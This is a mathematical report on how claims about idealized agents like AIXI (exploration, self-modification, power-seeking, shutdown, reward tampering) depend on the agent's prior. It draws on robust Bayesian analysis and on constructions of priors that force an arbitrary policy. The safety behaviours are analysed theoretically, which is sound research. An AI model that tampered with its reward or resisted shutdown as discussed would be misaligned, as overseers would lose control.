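# How Safety Conclusions About Idealized Agents Depend on the Choice of Prior

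## Idealized agents, their priors and the safety claims made about them

In AI theory, an idealized agent is a mathematical decision-maker with unlimited computing power. It starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the worlds it might be in, updates that distribution by Bayes' rule as it makes observations, and takes the action with the highest expected value. Writers on AI safety use such agents to argue about whether very capable systems would protect their goals from change, gather power, explore recklessly or hardly at all, tamper with their own reward, or let people switch them off.

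No existing system is an agent of this kind. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) treat AIXI, the best-known idealized agent, as the best understood formal limit of machine intelligence, but they concede that a significant gap separates it from current practice. The idealization is still useful because it makes an argument's assumptions explicit enough that one can change an assumption and check whether the conclusion still holds. Some safety conclusions hold whatever the agent believes at the outset, while others reverse when the prior changes a little. Some notation is needed to tell the two kinds apart.

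### The agent and its environment

At each step t, the agent chooses an action aₜ, and the environment returns a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation oₜ and a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. The history h is the record of all actions and percepts so far. A policy π maps each history to the agent's next action. An environment ν gives the probability of each next percept, given the history and the latest action. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot. Its actions move motors and send data packets, its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal.

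Most work on reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn from reward, assumes that the latest observation contains everything relevant to the next step. It also commonly assumes that no mistake is permanent. The general model drops both assumptions, so an environment may depend on the entire history and may contain traps, which are low-reward states that no action leads out of.

The model assumes that the agent sits outside its environment and affects it only by acting. Leike points out that this is accurate for a program playing chess but often false for a machine whose hardware is part of the world. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, call agents of the usual type "decoupled" and develop an alternative in which the agent predicts its own actions as well as its percepts. The distinction matters for arguments about self-modification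 because a decoupled agent's policy is not part of its world, so the theorist has to define separately what it would mean for the agent to change it.

Since the plain sum of future rewards may be infinite, the agent discounts. A discount function assigns step k a weight γₖ ≥ 0, with weights that add up to a finite total, and Γₜ stands for the sum of the weights from step t onwards. The most common choice is geometric, γₖ = γᵏ for some γ below 1. With γ = 0.99, the next 459 steps carry 99% of all the weight that remains. The value of policy π in environment ν after history h is then

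V(π, ν, h) = (1/Γₜ) · E[γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + … | h],

where E is the expectation when π interacts with ν. Dividing by Γₜ keeps value between 0 and 1. It also means that a policy earning the same reward r at every step has value r, whatever the discount function. A policy is optimal in ν if no other policy has a higher value there after any history.

### Acting without knowing the environment

If the agent knew its environment, finding the best policy would be a matter of planning alone. It does not know, so it gives each environment ν in some countable class a weight w(ν) > 0, with weights that sum to 1. These weights are its prior. To predict, the agent uses the weighted average of all the environments, the mixture

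ξ = Σ w(ν)ν.

When a percept e arrives after action a, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of each environment by ν(e | h, a) / ξ(e | h, a), so environments that predicted the percept well gain weight and the others lose it. The agent follows a policy that is optimal in ξ. At the start, the value of any policy in the mixture is simply the average of its values in the separate environments:

V(π, ξ) = Σ w(ν) V(π, ν).

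The prior influences behaviour through this sum. An environment with a tiny weight can still determine which of two policies the agent chooses if the policies differ greatly there and hardly at all elsewhere.

An agent has two options. The known option yields a reward of 0.80 per step. The untried option either yields 0.85 per step forever or is a trap, in which case trying it once yields 0 and makes every later action yield 0 too. These two possible environments differ only in what happens once the agent tries the untried option. The agent's base prior assigns probability 0.02 to the trap and 0.98 to the good environment.

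Suppose the agent keeps choosing the known option and receives 0.80 each time, as it predicted. That reward has probability 1 in both environments, so Bayes' rule leaves the probability of the trap at 0.02. Even after a million steps, the agent will have predicted every reward correctly but learned nothing about the alternative.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses a theorem from Marcus Hutter's earlier work, which guarantees that an agent's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the truth while it follows that policy. The guarantee does not extend to actions the agent never takes. Experience tends to correct a prior's errors about what happens under the agent's own policy (on-policy errors), but its errors about what would happen otherwise (off-policy errors) can last forever. Most of the safety claims concern things an agent might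 do but has not yet done.

### AIXI and the universal prior

A prior over two environments is easy to write down. An agent meant to handle any environment needs a much larger class, and a principled way to divide the prior weight among its members. The standard proposal builds on work by Ray Solomonoff in the 1960s and measures simplicity by the length of computer programs. It uses a universal Turing machine, an abstract computer that can run any program that any other computer can run. The particular machine chosen is called the reference machine. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the reference machine print x and halt. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has low complexity because a short loop can print it. The results of a million coin flips almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list.

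A program can enumerate the environments, and the complexity K(ν) of an environment ν is the complexity of its index in that enumeration. A prior is universal if it gives positive weight to every computable environment. The usual one sets w(ν) = 2^−K(ν), so an environment whose shortest description is ten bits longer than another's gets about a thousandth of the weight. AIXI, which Hutter proposed in 2000, is the agent that maximises value in the mixture of environments weighted by this prior.

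The class actually contains every "lower semicomputable" environment, meaning one whose probabilities a program can approach from below, though there may be no way to compute how close the approximation is. In such an environment, the probabilities of the possible next percepts may sum to less than 1. The missing probability can be read as the chance that the world ends or the agent dies. Leike and Hutter regard the missing probability as mainly a technical device and don't rely on this interpretation, but the interpretation does matter for arguments about death and shutdown.

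AIXI is incomputable, and it is optimal only relative to its prior. According to Genewein and colleagues, no agent earns more expected reward than AIXI on average over all computable environments under the universal prior, though others may do better in particular environments. The prior is called universal because it covers all computable environments, but the weight it gives each one depends on the reference machine. Different programs are short on a different machine, which changes the weights and yields a different agent.

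### Why the choice of machine is nearly harmless for prediction

Any universal machine can simulate any other using a fixed program called a compiler. If the compilers between two machines are at most c bits long, any environment's complexity on one machine differs from its complexity on the other by at most c bits. This result, the invariance theorem, limits how far two universal priors can diverge. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculate that once both sets of weights sum to 1, switching machines changes any environment's weight by at most a factor of 4^c.

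That factor can be enormous. With a 100-bit compiler it is 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰. Prediction can still work well despite it, because the extra loss from a bad prior grows at most with the logarithm of the factor. If the true source of a sequence is μ, and the mixture gives μ weight w(μ), then the mixture gives any string x a probability of at least w(μ)·μ(x). A forecast's log loss is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. The mixture's total log loss therefore exceeds that of μ by at most log₂(1/w(μ)) bits, however long the sequence runs. A factor of 4¹⁰⁰ in the weight adds at most 200 bits to this limit.

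Researchers disagree about how much reassurance the invariance theorem offers. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), algorithmic information theorists usually treat the choice of machine as largely insignificant and prove only theorems that hold for every machine. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) describes the existing literature as finding the method highly dependent on the machine. The two views are compatible because the invariance theorem concerns long-run totals. Leike notes that the theorem's constant may be large enough to rule out any finite-time guarantee independent of the machine. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, adds that invariance falls well short of showing that two universal priors make the same predictions. The complexity of a particular sequence chosen in advance can differ by any amount between two machines.

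The logarithmic dependence on the prior weight also holds only for an exact predictor. Li and Teng study predictors that approximate the mixture with a small average error η, as any trained system would. In the worst case, the approximation adds an error of order η/w(μ), with no logarithm. If one machine gives an environment a trillion times less weight than another does, the added error there can be a trillion times larger for the same η. Averaged over environments drawn from the prior, the added error is only of order η, so the large errors occur in environments with low prior weight.

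Even for an exact Bayesian, mistakes are harder to recover from when acting than when predicting. A forecaster incurs the loss from a wrong forecast once, then learns from the outcome. An agent that takes a wrong action may end up in a trap, and if it wrongly avoids an action, it has no outcome to learn from. Leike and Hutter show that no counterpart of the invariance theorem can hold for AIXI.

### Three distributions that share a name

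So far, "prior" has meant the agent's weights over environments. In safety arguments, the word also refers to two other distributions, and a result about one of the three may imply nothing about the others.

An agent may assign probabilities P(θ) to a person's possible preferences θ. It tries to satisfy θ but can't observe it directly, so it treats human choices, including a reach for the off switch, as evidence. AIXI has no separate distribution over preferences. Its prior covers the reward function along with the rest of the environment, as Genewein and colleagues explain, but AIXI receives its reward as an input at each step and pursues that input. An agent uncertain about θ must instead work out what counts as success.

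The distribution over goals describes the analyst's uncertainty about what a future agent will want. The analyst can assign probabilities to the agent's possible goals and ask how many of them would lead it to behave in a certain way. The agent may be certain of its goal and its environment. A claim such as "most goals favour gaining resources" depends on how the analyst counts goals, and changing the agent's beliefs about its environment does not change that count.

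In the two-option problem, the trap probability of 0.02 is part of the agent's prior over environments. If the agent also suspects that its owner would prefer it not to take the untried option, that suspicion is part of its beliefs about what humans want. If an outside observer cannot tell whether the agent cares about the payoffs, the observer's uncertainty is a distribution over the agent's goals.

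The main safety claims divide among the three as follows.

| Claim about | Distribution it mainly rests on | What that distribution has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Agent's prior over environments | How likely an untried action is to bring better rewards or a trap |
| Self-modification | Agent's prior over environments | What would follow if the agent changed its policy or goals |
| Power-seeking | Analyst's distribution over goals | For how many goals it pays to keep more options open |
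| Shutdown | Agent's beliefs about what humans want | Whether a human's wish to stop the agent is good evidence that it should stop |
| Reward tampering | Agent's prior over environments | Whether reward follows the intended task or the device that records it |

The assignments are not exclusive. Self-modification also depends on whether the agent judges its future by its current goals or by the goals it would have after the change, which is not a probabilistic assumption. Shutdown belongs in another row if the agent has no beliefs about human wishes. For AIXI, being switched off is one more event in the environment, and its attitude toward shutdown depends on the rewards its prior leads it to expect afterward.

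### Three grades of robustness

A claim is most robust when it holds for every prior in a stated class, but it covers only those priors. For example, on-policy predictions converge under any prior that gives the true environment positive weight, however small. If the prior gives that environment no weight, convergence is no longer guaranteed.

Other claims hold only for priors near a particular base prior. Anyone making such a claim has to say how far the prior may move and how to measure the distance. In the two-option problem, one could vary the trap probability between 0.01 and 0.03 and check whether the agent's choice stays the same. Statisticians who work on robust Bayesian analysis often mix a small share of another distribution into the base prior, which allows hypotheses that the base prior left out. A conclusion that still holds when a fifth of the probability moves is far stronger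 than one that fails when a millionth moves.

The weakest claims hold for some priors in the class and fail for others. Such a claim can still be correct about a particular agent if there is reason to think that the agent has a prior under which the claim holds. Without that reason, the conclusion only reflects the theorist's choice of prior.

The same grades apply to beliefs about human wishes and to distributions over goals, but the class and the permitted change must be restated for each. A claim may also have different grades for different distributions. For example, a theorem that holds for every goal the analyst can imagine may still assume that the agent knows its environment exactly, in which case it doesn't establish that the conclusion survives a change in the agent's prior.

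## How robust Bayesian analysis measures dependence on a prior

Robust Bayesian analysis replaces the single prior with a set of priors and measures how much the conclusions vary across the set. According to *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (Watson and Holmes, 2015), the field was most active from the 1980s to the mid-1990s. Its motive was older, since Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, two founders of modern Bayesian statistics, had both conceded that people hold their probabilities only vaguely, so a prior written as exact numbers is an approximation.

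In what follows, the set of priors belongs to the analyst, while the agent has one prior and acts on it. (Some agents instead carry the whole set into their decisions, for instance by the maximin rule, which picks the action whose worst expected value over the set is highest.)

### The contamination class

The standard set of priors is the ε-contamination class. Write p₀ for the base prior, q for another distribution called the contaminant, and ε for a number between 0 and 1. The class contains every prior of the form

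p = (1 − ε)p₀ + εq,

where q ranges over some stated set Q. With ε = 0.1, a tenth of the prior weight can go anywhere that Q permits, and the other nine tenths stay where the base prior put them.

Giacomini, Kitagawa and Read (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Analysis for Econometrics*, trace the idea to Peter Huber, who in 1973 let Q contain every distribution and found exact formulas for the resulting range of posterior probabilities. James Berger adopted the class in 1984 and 1985, arguing that nobody can elicit a prior without error in a finite amount of time. Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, compared three choices of Q: all distributions, all symmetric distributions with a single peak, and all contaminants that leave the mixed prior p with a single peak. They also studied selecting the prior in the class that gave the observed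 data the highest probability.

Another way to define nearness is to take all priors within a fixed Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much one distribution differs from another) of the base prior. One can also mix geometrically, by multiplying p₀^(1 − ε) by q^ε and rescaling. Neither method can give weight to a hypothesis that has zero probability under the base prior, whereas ordinary contamination can.

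The method of mixing can also change how robust the results are for hypotheses that the base prior includes. Using 20 simulated coin tosses, Al-Labadi, Fazeli Asl and Wang (2019), in *Measuring Bayesian Robustness Using Rényi Divergence*, measured how sharply the posterior curves away from its original form as ε increases from zero. For a uniform base prior and a contaminant concentrated around one half, their measure was 0.21 under ordinary contamination and 0.10 under geometric mixing. For a base prior that favoured low probabilities of heads and a contaminant concentrated around one quarter, the values were 0.33 and 3.01, respectively. Describing a conclusion as "robust to the prior" therefore means little unless the class of priors is specified.

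### The range of a posterior probability

Let P₀(A) be the posterior probability that the base prior gives to some set of hypotheses A, and let m₀ be the probability it gave to the data before they arrived. Each hypothesis gave the data some probability too. Divide that probability by m₀ and call the largest such ratio among the hypotheses in A r(A). With e = ε/(1 − ε), Huber's formulas for arbitrary contaminants, as Al-Labadi and Evans (2015), in *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures*, present them, are

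lowest probability of A = P₀(A) / (1 + e·r(not A)),

highest probability of A = (P₀(A) + e·r(A)) / (1 + e·r(A)).

The analyst gets the lowest value by putting the whole contaminant on the hypothesis outside A that best fits the data, and the highest by putting it on the best-fitting hypothesis inside A.

One of Al-Labadi and Evans's data sets shows how wide the range can be. They drew 20 numbers from a normal distribution with variance 1 and got a sample mean of 0.2591. Their base prior for the unknown true mean was normal, with mean 0.5 and variance 1. Under that prior, the posterior probability that the true mean is positive is 0.89. With ε = 0.1 and arbitrary contaminants, that probability can range from 0.70 to 0.93. If the contaminant must be a normal distribution with variance 1 and any mean, the range shrinks to between 0.889 and 0.894.

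The wide range comes from contaminants that nobody would have proposed in advance, such as one that puts all its weight on a true mean of exactly 0.2591. Watson and Holmes note that statisticians usually restrict Q to keep it from becoming too big. Besides single-peaked contaminants, statisticians have used contaminants that agree with the base prior about each parameter separately and differ only in how the parameters depend on one another. Moreno, Martinez and Cano require the contaminant to match the base prior's probabilities on chosen sets. Each restriction reflects an assumption the analyst is willing to make, and the narrower range is only as credible as that assumption.

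Requiring contaminants to be single-peaked makes sense when the unknown is a number on a line, but not when an idealized agent's prior is over environments, which have no natural order. An analyst who wants to exclude strange contaminants then needs another criterion, such as the length of the programs that describe them, which again makes the analysis depend on the choice of reference machine.

More data need not narrow the range. Before the 20 draws, the base prior gave a positive mean probability 0.69, and contamination with ε = 0.1 could move this only between 0.62 and 0.72. The data more than doubled the width of the range. (When every possible observation would widen it, statisticians call the effect dilation.)

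### How evidence changes a contaminant's weight

The widening happens because the contaminant's share of the posterior can differ greatly from its share of the prior. Let m_q be the probability that the contaminant gave to the data. By Bayes' rule, the contaminant's posterior weight is

λ = ε·m_q / ((1 − ε)m₀ + ε·m_q).

In odds form, λ/(1 − λ) equals ε/(1 − ε) multiplied by m_q/m₀. Evidence lowers the contaminant's weight only if the contaminant assigned that evidence a lower probability than the base prior did. If both assigned it the same probability, λ stays at ε.

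If the contaminant predicted the evidence better than the base prior did, its weight grows, sometimes by a very large factor. Al-Labadi and Evans repeated their experiment with 20 draws from a normal distribution centred on 4, again using the base prior centred on 0.5. The sample mean was 4.0867, far out in the tail of what the base prior predicted, which statisticians call a prior-data conflict. The best possible contaminant gave the data 4.7 times the probability that the base prior gave in the first experiment, and 2,097 times in the second. With a prior share of 1%, such a contaminant would end with about 4.5% of the posterior in the first experiment and about 95% in the second.

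The contaminant does not have to be concentrated near the right answer either. In the second experiment, a normal contaminant centred on 3 with variance 1 gained a factor of 261, while one still centred on 0.5 but with variance 50 gained a factor of 58. Al-Labadi and Evans conclude that inferences are robust in practice when the data do not conflict with the base prior, and that robustness may fail when they do.

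The weight λ also yields a measure of sensitivity to very small contaminations. Let E₀ and E_q be the posterior expectations of some quantity, such as the reward from an action, under the base prior and under the contaminant. The expectation under the mixed prior is E₀ + λ(E_q − E₀). As ε leaves zero, λ grows at the rate m_q/m₀, so the expectation changes at the rate

(m_q/m₀)(E_q − E₀).

The slope depends on both how well the contaminant predicted the data and how far its answer differs from the base prior's. If the contaminant predicted the data badly, it has almost no effect even when its answer is radically different. A slight difference can matter a great deal if the contaminant predicted the data well. *The Prior Influence Function in Variational Bayes* (Giordano, Broderick and Jordan, 2016) derives the same slope in its appendix, although an equation in its main text inverts the ratio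 of the two probabilities.

The slope is a poor guide to larger contaminations. In the experiment with the sample mean of 4.0867, extrapolating the best contaminant's slope to ε = 0.01 gives a shift in the expectation of 21 times the distance between E₀ and E_q. The actual shift cannot exceed that distance, and here it is about 95% of it. Giordano and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation modelled on a study of small business loans, with 30 sites and 3,000 businesses. The estimate changed steeply as ε rose from zero, then levelled off almost at once. They therefore proposed replacing the slope at zero with an approximate average over the interval from 0 to 1.

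For an agent, the slope can mislead in the other direction, because actions change at thresholds. A decision can stay the same over a range of ε and then switch. For this reason, Watson and Holmes argue for judging a model's errors by their effect on the decision at hand. Their example is a statistician who fits a normal distribution to data from an exponential one, which is heavily skewed. With a large sample, the error may hardly affect the estimated average but badly distort the estimated probability that a value falls in a given interval.

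### The parts of a prior that data cannot revise

The case in which m_q equals m₀ is common enough to have its own theory. Economists often work with models in which several values of a parameter θ imply the same probability distribution over data sets, so no amount of data can tell those values apart. In *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, Giacomini and Kitagawa (2020) group such values into what they call an identified set, labelled by φ. The data can reveal φ but not where θ lies within the set.

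The posterior probability that θ lies in a set A is then

P(A | data) = ∫ P(A | φ) dP(φ | data).

The data change how likely each group is, but not P(A | φ), the division of weight inside a group. Giacomini and Kitagawa call the prior on φ revisable and the prior on θ given φ unrevisable. With enough data, the influence of the revisable prior fades, but the unrevisable prior still determines the shape of the posterior within the identified set, however much data there are.

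Giacomini and Kitagawa had economic models in mind, but the split applies equally to an agent that keeps to one policy. Here θ is the environment, and φ is how the environment responds to that policy. Two environments with the same φ assign the same probability to every history as long as the agent follows the policy. The on-policy part of the prior is revisable, while the off-policy part, which covers what would happen if the agent did something else, is unrevisable except where it is tied to on-policy behaviour.

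That exception can be misleading. Suppose an agent's prior says that traps are rare in environments where the known option pays 0.80 and common where it pays 0.70. Once the agent learns which payoff it gets, its probability for a trap changes, even though it has learned only about the payoff. The assumed link between payoffs and traps came from the prior, and no payoff from the known option can test it. Giacomini, Kitagawa and Read make the corresponding point about economic models. They argue that a change from prior to posterior is not evidence that the data can determine the parameter, so one should vary the prior and check whether the posterior changes with it.

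Giacomini and Kitagawa's remedy is to keep a single prior on φ and allow every possible division of weight inside each group. The lowest posterior probability of a set is the probability that it contains the whole identified set, and the highest is the probability that it overlaps the identified set. For an agent that has only ever used the known option in the two-option problem, the identified set contains both the trap and the good environment. The data therefore don't narrow the ranges that the two environments allow, which are 0 to 1 for the probability of the trap and 0 to 0.85 for the expected reward of the untried option.

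The influence of the unrevisable part of the prior varies widely between applications. Giacomini and Kitagawa applied their method to a standard model of how monetary policy affects output. When they assumed only the direction of certain effects, the usual Bayesian results came largely from the unrevisable prior. Every interval they reported with at least 90% posterior probability under all the allowed priors included an effect of zero. By contrast, *Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions* (2026), a study of the oil market, found that the unrevisable prior had little influence on the estimated effects of an oil supply shock, because the model's restrictions allowed very little variation within each group. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) points out that the choices of a policymaker who follows Bayes' rule in such a model will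 also depend on the unrevisable prior, even with unlimited data.

Unlike an economist, an agent can change its policy, and so change which of its beliefs data can revise. Trying the untried option once would settle whether it is a trap, but the agent decides whether to try it using the same prior that the experiment would correct.

### The two-option problem solved

Under the agent's base prior, the trap probability is 0.02, so the untried option has an expected value of 0.98 × 0.85 = 0.833. The known option is worth 0.80, so the agent chooses the untried one.

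If a contaminant puts all its weight on the trap, trying the option is worth nothing under that contaminant, so its value under the mixed prior is (1 − ε) × 0.833. This falls below 0.80 once ε exceeds 1 − 0.80/0.833, or about 0.04, and the agent then stays with the known option. At that threshold, the total probability of a trap is about 0.059, up from 0.02.

Restricting the contaminant raises the value of ε at which the choice reverses. If the contaminant can assign the trap a probability of at most one half, trying the option is worth at least 0.425 under the contaminant, and the choice reverses only when ε reaches about 0.08. If the contaminant can assign the trap a probability of at most 0.058, no value of ε reverses the choice.

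Once the agent has decided to stay, the base prior and the contaminant both give its payoffs probability 1, so m_q/m₀ is 1, the contaminant keeps its weight of 0.04, and the agent never tries the option. Berger and Berliner's method of picking the prior that best predicted the data would not help, since every prior in the class gives those data the same probability.

Suppose that under another contaminant the untried option is still a trap, but each payoff from the known option is 0.80 with probability one half, and 0.70 or 0.90 with probability one quarter each. The expected payoff is still 0.80, so both options start with the same values as under the first contaminant. Unlike the odds on the first contaminant, however, the odds on this one halve each time the agent sees a payoff of exactly 0.80.

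| Payoffs of 0.80 seen so far | Weight if the contaminant gave each one probability 1 | Weight if the contaminant gave each one probability ½ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.0013 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.00004 |

After a single payoff, the second contaminant has too little weight to make staying forever better than trying the option. A patient agent may still wait a few more steps, since each payoff tests the contaminant and waiting loses little reward, but it will eventually try the option if the payoffs stay at 0.80. Both contaminants include the same trap and start with the same weight, but only the second disappears, because its payoff prediction for the agent's present policy is wrong.

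### Small losses of value and large changes of action

The two-option agent changed its behaviour completely but gave up little as judged by its base prior, accepting 0.80 instead of 0.833. This holds in general. The following bound is original to this report.

Write V₀(π) for the value of policy π under the base prior and V_q(π) for its value under the contaminant, both between 0 and 1. Because value in a mixture is an average, the value of π under the contaminated prior is (1 − ε)V₀(π) + εV_q(π). Let π₀ be the best policy under the base prior and π_ε the best under the contaminated one. Since π_ε does at least as well as π₀ under the contaminated prior,

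(1 − ε)V₀(π_ε) + εV_q(π_ε) ≥ (1 − ε)V₀(π₀) + εV_q(π₀).

Rearranging gives

V₀(π₀) − V₀(π_ε) ≤ (ε/(1 − ε)) · (V_q(π_ε) − V_q(π₀)) ≤ ε/(1 − ε).

The last step uses only the fact that two values between 0 and 1 differ by at most 1. With ε = 0.04, the loss for any contaminant is at most 0.042. In the two-option problem it is 0.033.

Contamination does even less harm to prediction. The contaminated mixture gives every sequence of percepts at least 1 − ε times the probability that the base mixture gives it, so its total log loss exceeds the base mixture's by at most log₂(1/(1 − ε)) bits. For ε = 0.04, this bound is about 0.06 bits over the agent's entire lifetime.

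Neither bound restricts what the agent does, which is what safety claims are usually about. Two policies with nearly equal value under the base prior can have no action in common. One might try every option and the other none, or one might accept a modification that the other resists. If the two policies are exactly tied under the base prior, an arbitrarily small contaminant can determine which has the higher value. A theorem about an agent's value can therefore hold for all priors near the base prior while a claim about its behaviour fails for most of them.

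Showing that a behaviour is robust requires a gap in value. Suppose that under the base prior, the best policy that shows the behaviour beats every policy that lacks it by at least Δ. The bound then implies that no contaminant can remove the behaviour while ε/(1 − ε) < Δ, or equivalently ε < Δ/(1 + Δ). In the two-option problem, Δ is 0.033, so the guarantee holds up to ε = 0.032. The trap contaminant needed a slightly larger ε because the known option is worth only 0.80 under it too, rather than 1. An argument that an agent will do something gives no such guarantee without an estimate of how much better the agent expects to do as a result.

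The value bound has two limits. First, it covers loss under the base prior, and the loss in the actual environment can be larger. If the untried option is good, an agent that avoids it loses 0.05 at every step, which exceeds the bound of 0.042. Second, that figure applies only at the start. Once the agent has seen some data, the contaminant's posterior weight λ replaces ε, and the loss under the updated base prior can be as large as λ/(1 − λ). If the contaminant started with weight 0.04 and gave the data a thousand times the probability that the base prior did, λ/(1 − λ) is about 42. Since no loss can exceed 1, the bound is then uninformative.

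The bound covers every contaminant, including ones designed to steer the agent. A universal prior stays universal whatever is mixed into it, because every computable environment keeps at least 1 − ε of its original weight. A dogmatic prior can therefore be built by mixing in environments that permanently punish the agent for leaving one chosen policy.

### Brittleness and stability

Some statisticians argue that Bayesian conclusions are far more fragile than all this suggests. In *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World*, Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013) proved that a model may make the largest possible prediction error even after conditioning on an arbitrarily large number of measurements of finite precision. This can happen even when the model matches the true source of the data as closely as one likes, either in the probabilities it gives to events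 or in any finite number of summary features. They narrow this claim in a shorter paper, *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (2013), where they write that Bayesian methods are robust when the number of possible outcomes is finite, but could be generically brittle for continuous systems when the modeller has only finite information about the source.

A simplified case shows how a tiny change can have such an effect. Suppose the data are a long list of precise measurements, and the base model gives that exact list a probability of 10⁻³⁰. Such a low probability is ordinary, because any particular long list is improbable. Now suppose we mix in a contaminant with a share of 10⁻²⁰ and concentrate all of it on that list. The new model's probability for any event differs from the old one's by at most 10⁻²⁰. But after the list is observed, the odds favour the contaminant by ten billion to one,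 so further predictions depend almost entirely on it. Finer measurements or longer lists reduce m₀, the base model's probability for the data, so an even smaller contaminant can have the same effect. Owhadi and colleagues conclude that learning and robustness conflict. A model learns quickly when its hypotheses give the data very different probabilities, but large ratios between those probabilities also allow a small contaminant to dominate the predictions.

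The main reply is a stability theorem in Sprungk's *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2020). The theorem uses total variation distance, which is the largest difference in the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. For fixed data and a fixed likelihood, the distance between two posteriors is at most 2/Z times the distance between their priors. Here Z is the average likelihood of the data under the base prior, with the likelihood scaled to be at most 1. For any given data, a small enough change in the prior therefore causes only a small change in the posterior.

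How small the change in the prior must be depends on Z. On this scale, Z can be as large as the reciprocal of the best contaminant's advantage, which is 1/4.7 in Al-Labadi and Evans's first experiment and 1/2,097 in the second. Contamination with ε = 0.01 moves the prior by at most 0.01, so with these values of Z, the posterior moves by at most 0.094 in the first experiment. In the second, the theorem gives no information unless ε is below about 0.0002. Sprungk acknowledges this growing sensitivity and explains it with an example. If the prior spreads its weight smoothly over a continuum, removing a tiny region around the true value barely changes the prior in total variation. But as data accumulate, the original posterior concentrates around the true value, while the altered one concentrates elsewhere.

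The theorem and the brittleness results are compatible because they concern different changes. Sprungk fixes the data and then shrinks the change, whereas Owhadi and colleagues fix the size of the change, however small, and choose the worst change of that size. Sprungk also stresses that whether inference counts as robust depends on how one measures the change. When the model of the data changes as well as the prior, Sprungk's bounds use the logarithm of the probability that each hypothesis gives to the data. In the example of the long list, the contaminant raises the list's probability from 10⁻³⁰ to 10⁻²⁰, which is negligible in total variation but increases the natural logarithm by 23.

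The most damaging contaminations are somewhat less of a concern for the agents in safety arguments. Contamination never removes the true environment from the prior, since that environment keeps at least 1 − ε of its weight. The analyst also picks the worst contaminant after seeing the data, whereas an agent's prior is fixed in advance. For a contaminant chosen beforehand, the average of m_q/m₀ over data drawn from the base prior is at most 1. By Markov's inequality, the chance that the contaminant gains a factor of a thousand or more is then at most one in a thousand. If the base prior predicts well, a contaminant with a small weight will rarely dominate the posterior by chance.

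Stable beliefs do not guarantee stable actions. In the two-option problem, both environments give the observed payoffs probability 1, so Z is 1, its highest possible value, and the stability theorem applies in its strongest form. Contamination with ε = 0.04 moves the agent's beliefs less than 0.04 from those under the base prior, and further payoffs never widen that gap. Yet the difference is enough to keep the agent from ever trying the better option.

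## Universal priors that make an agent follow any chosen policy

The definition of a universal prior sets no minimum weight for any single environment. Leike and Hutter used this freedom to construct universal priors under which AIXI behaves very badly. One of these priors makes AIXI follow almost any computable policy, as long as the policy's expected future reward stays above a small threshold.

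The constructions rely on a lemma about mixing. Take a universal mixture ξ, any environment ρ from the same class, and two rational numbers q > 0 and q′ ≥ 0 that add up to at most 1. Then

ξ′ = qξ + q′ρ

is a universal mixture too. In the new prior, each environment keeps q times its old weight, and ρ gains q′ on top. No weight drops to zero, so the prior is still universal. With q = 0.001, a theorist can put 99.9% of the weight on one hand-picked environment without violating the definition.

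### A prior under which all policies tie

Leike and Hutter describe a reference machine for an agent with a finite lifetime of m steps, meaning that its discount function gives no weight to anything after step m. Under the resulting prior, which they call the indifference prior, every policy has exactly the same expected value.

The agent has two possible actions, 0 and 1, and the machine reads the first m bits of each program as a scrambling key. Wherever the key has a 1, the machine flips the agent's action before passing it to the rest of the program, which runs as it would on an ordinary machine. A program's weight depends only on its length, so all keys are equally likely.

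In a one-step lifetime, a program might give a reward of 1 for pressing a button and 0 for not pressing it. Key 0 keeps these rewards and key 1 swaps them. Both versions have the same weight, so the expected reward is one half whatever the agent does. The same cancellation happens for every program at every step. Experience doesn't help, because each bit of the key affects only one step and earlier steps contain no information about the next bit. The agent's behaviour therefore depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

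Leike and Hutter regard this machine as unnatural. It has no programs of m bits or fewer, and the theorem no longer applies if the agent's lifetime grows beyond the one the machine was built for.

### The dogmatic prior

The more important construction works for any discount function. Leike and Hutter prove that, for any computable policy π, universal mixture ξ and ε > 0, some universal mixture ξ′ makes the next action of π the only optimal one after any history h in which the agent has followed π and V(π, ξ, h) > ε. (Here ε is a value threshold, not the share of a contaminant.) They call this prior dogmatic because the agent conforms to an arbitrary ideology for fear of permanent punishment.

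The proof begins with an environment ν. As long as every action matches π, ν produces percepts with the same probabilities as ξ. From the first action that departs from π, ν gives a reward of 0 forever. This environment belongs to the class because π is computable and a program can approximate ξ from below.

The new mixture is

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ,

which is universal by the lemma. Its two weights add up to less than 1. After rescaling, ν has a share of 1/(1 + ε) and ξ has the remaining ε/(1 + ε). With ε = 0.01, the punishing environment has 99.0% of the weight.

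While the agent follows π, ν and ξ give every percept the same probability, so their shares never change.

It remains to compare the agent's choices after history h. If it keeps following π, it expects the same reward from ν as from ξ, so the value of conforming is

V(π, ξ′, h) = V(π, ξ, h) > ε.

If the agent takes any other action, it gets nothing in ν and at most 1, the maximum value, in ξ. Deviating is therefore worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. So the agent follows π, its next history again agrees with π, and the same comparison applies at the next step.

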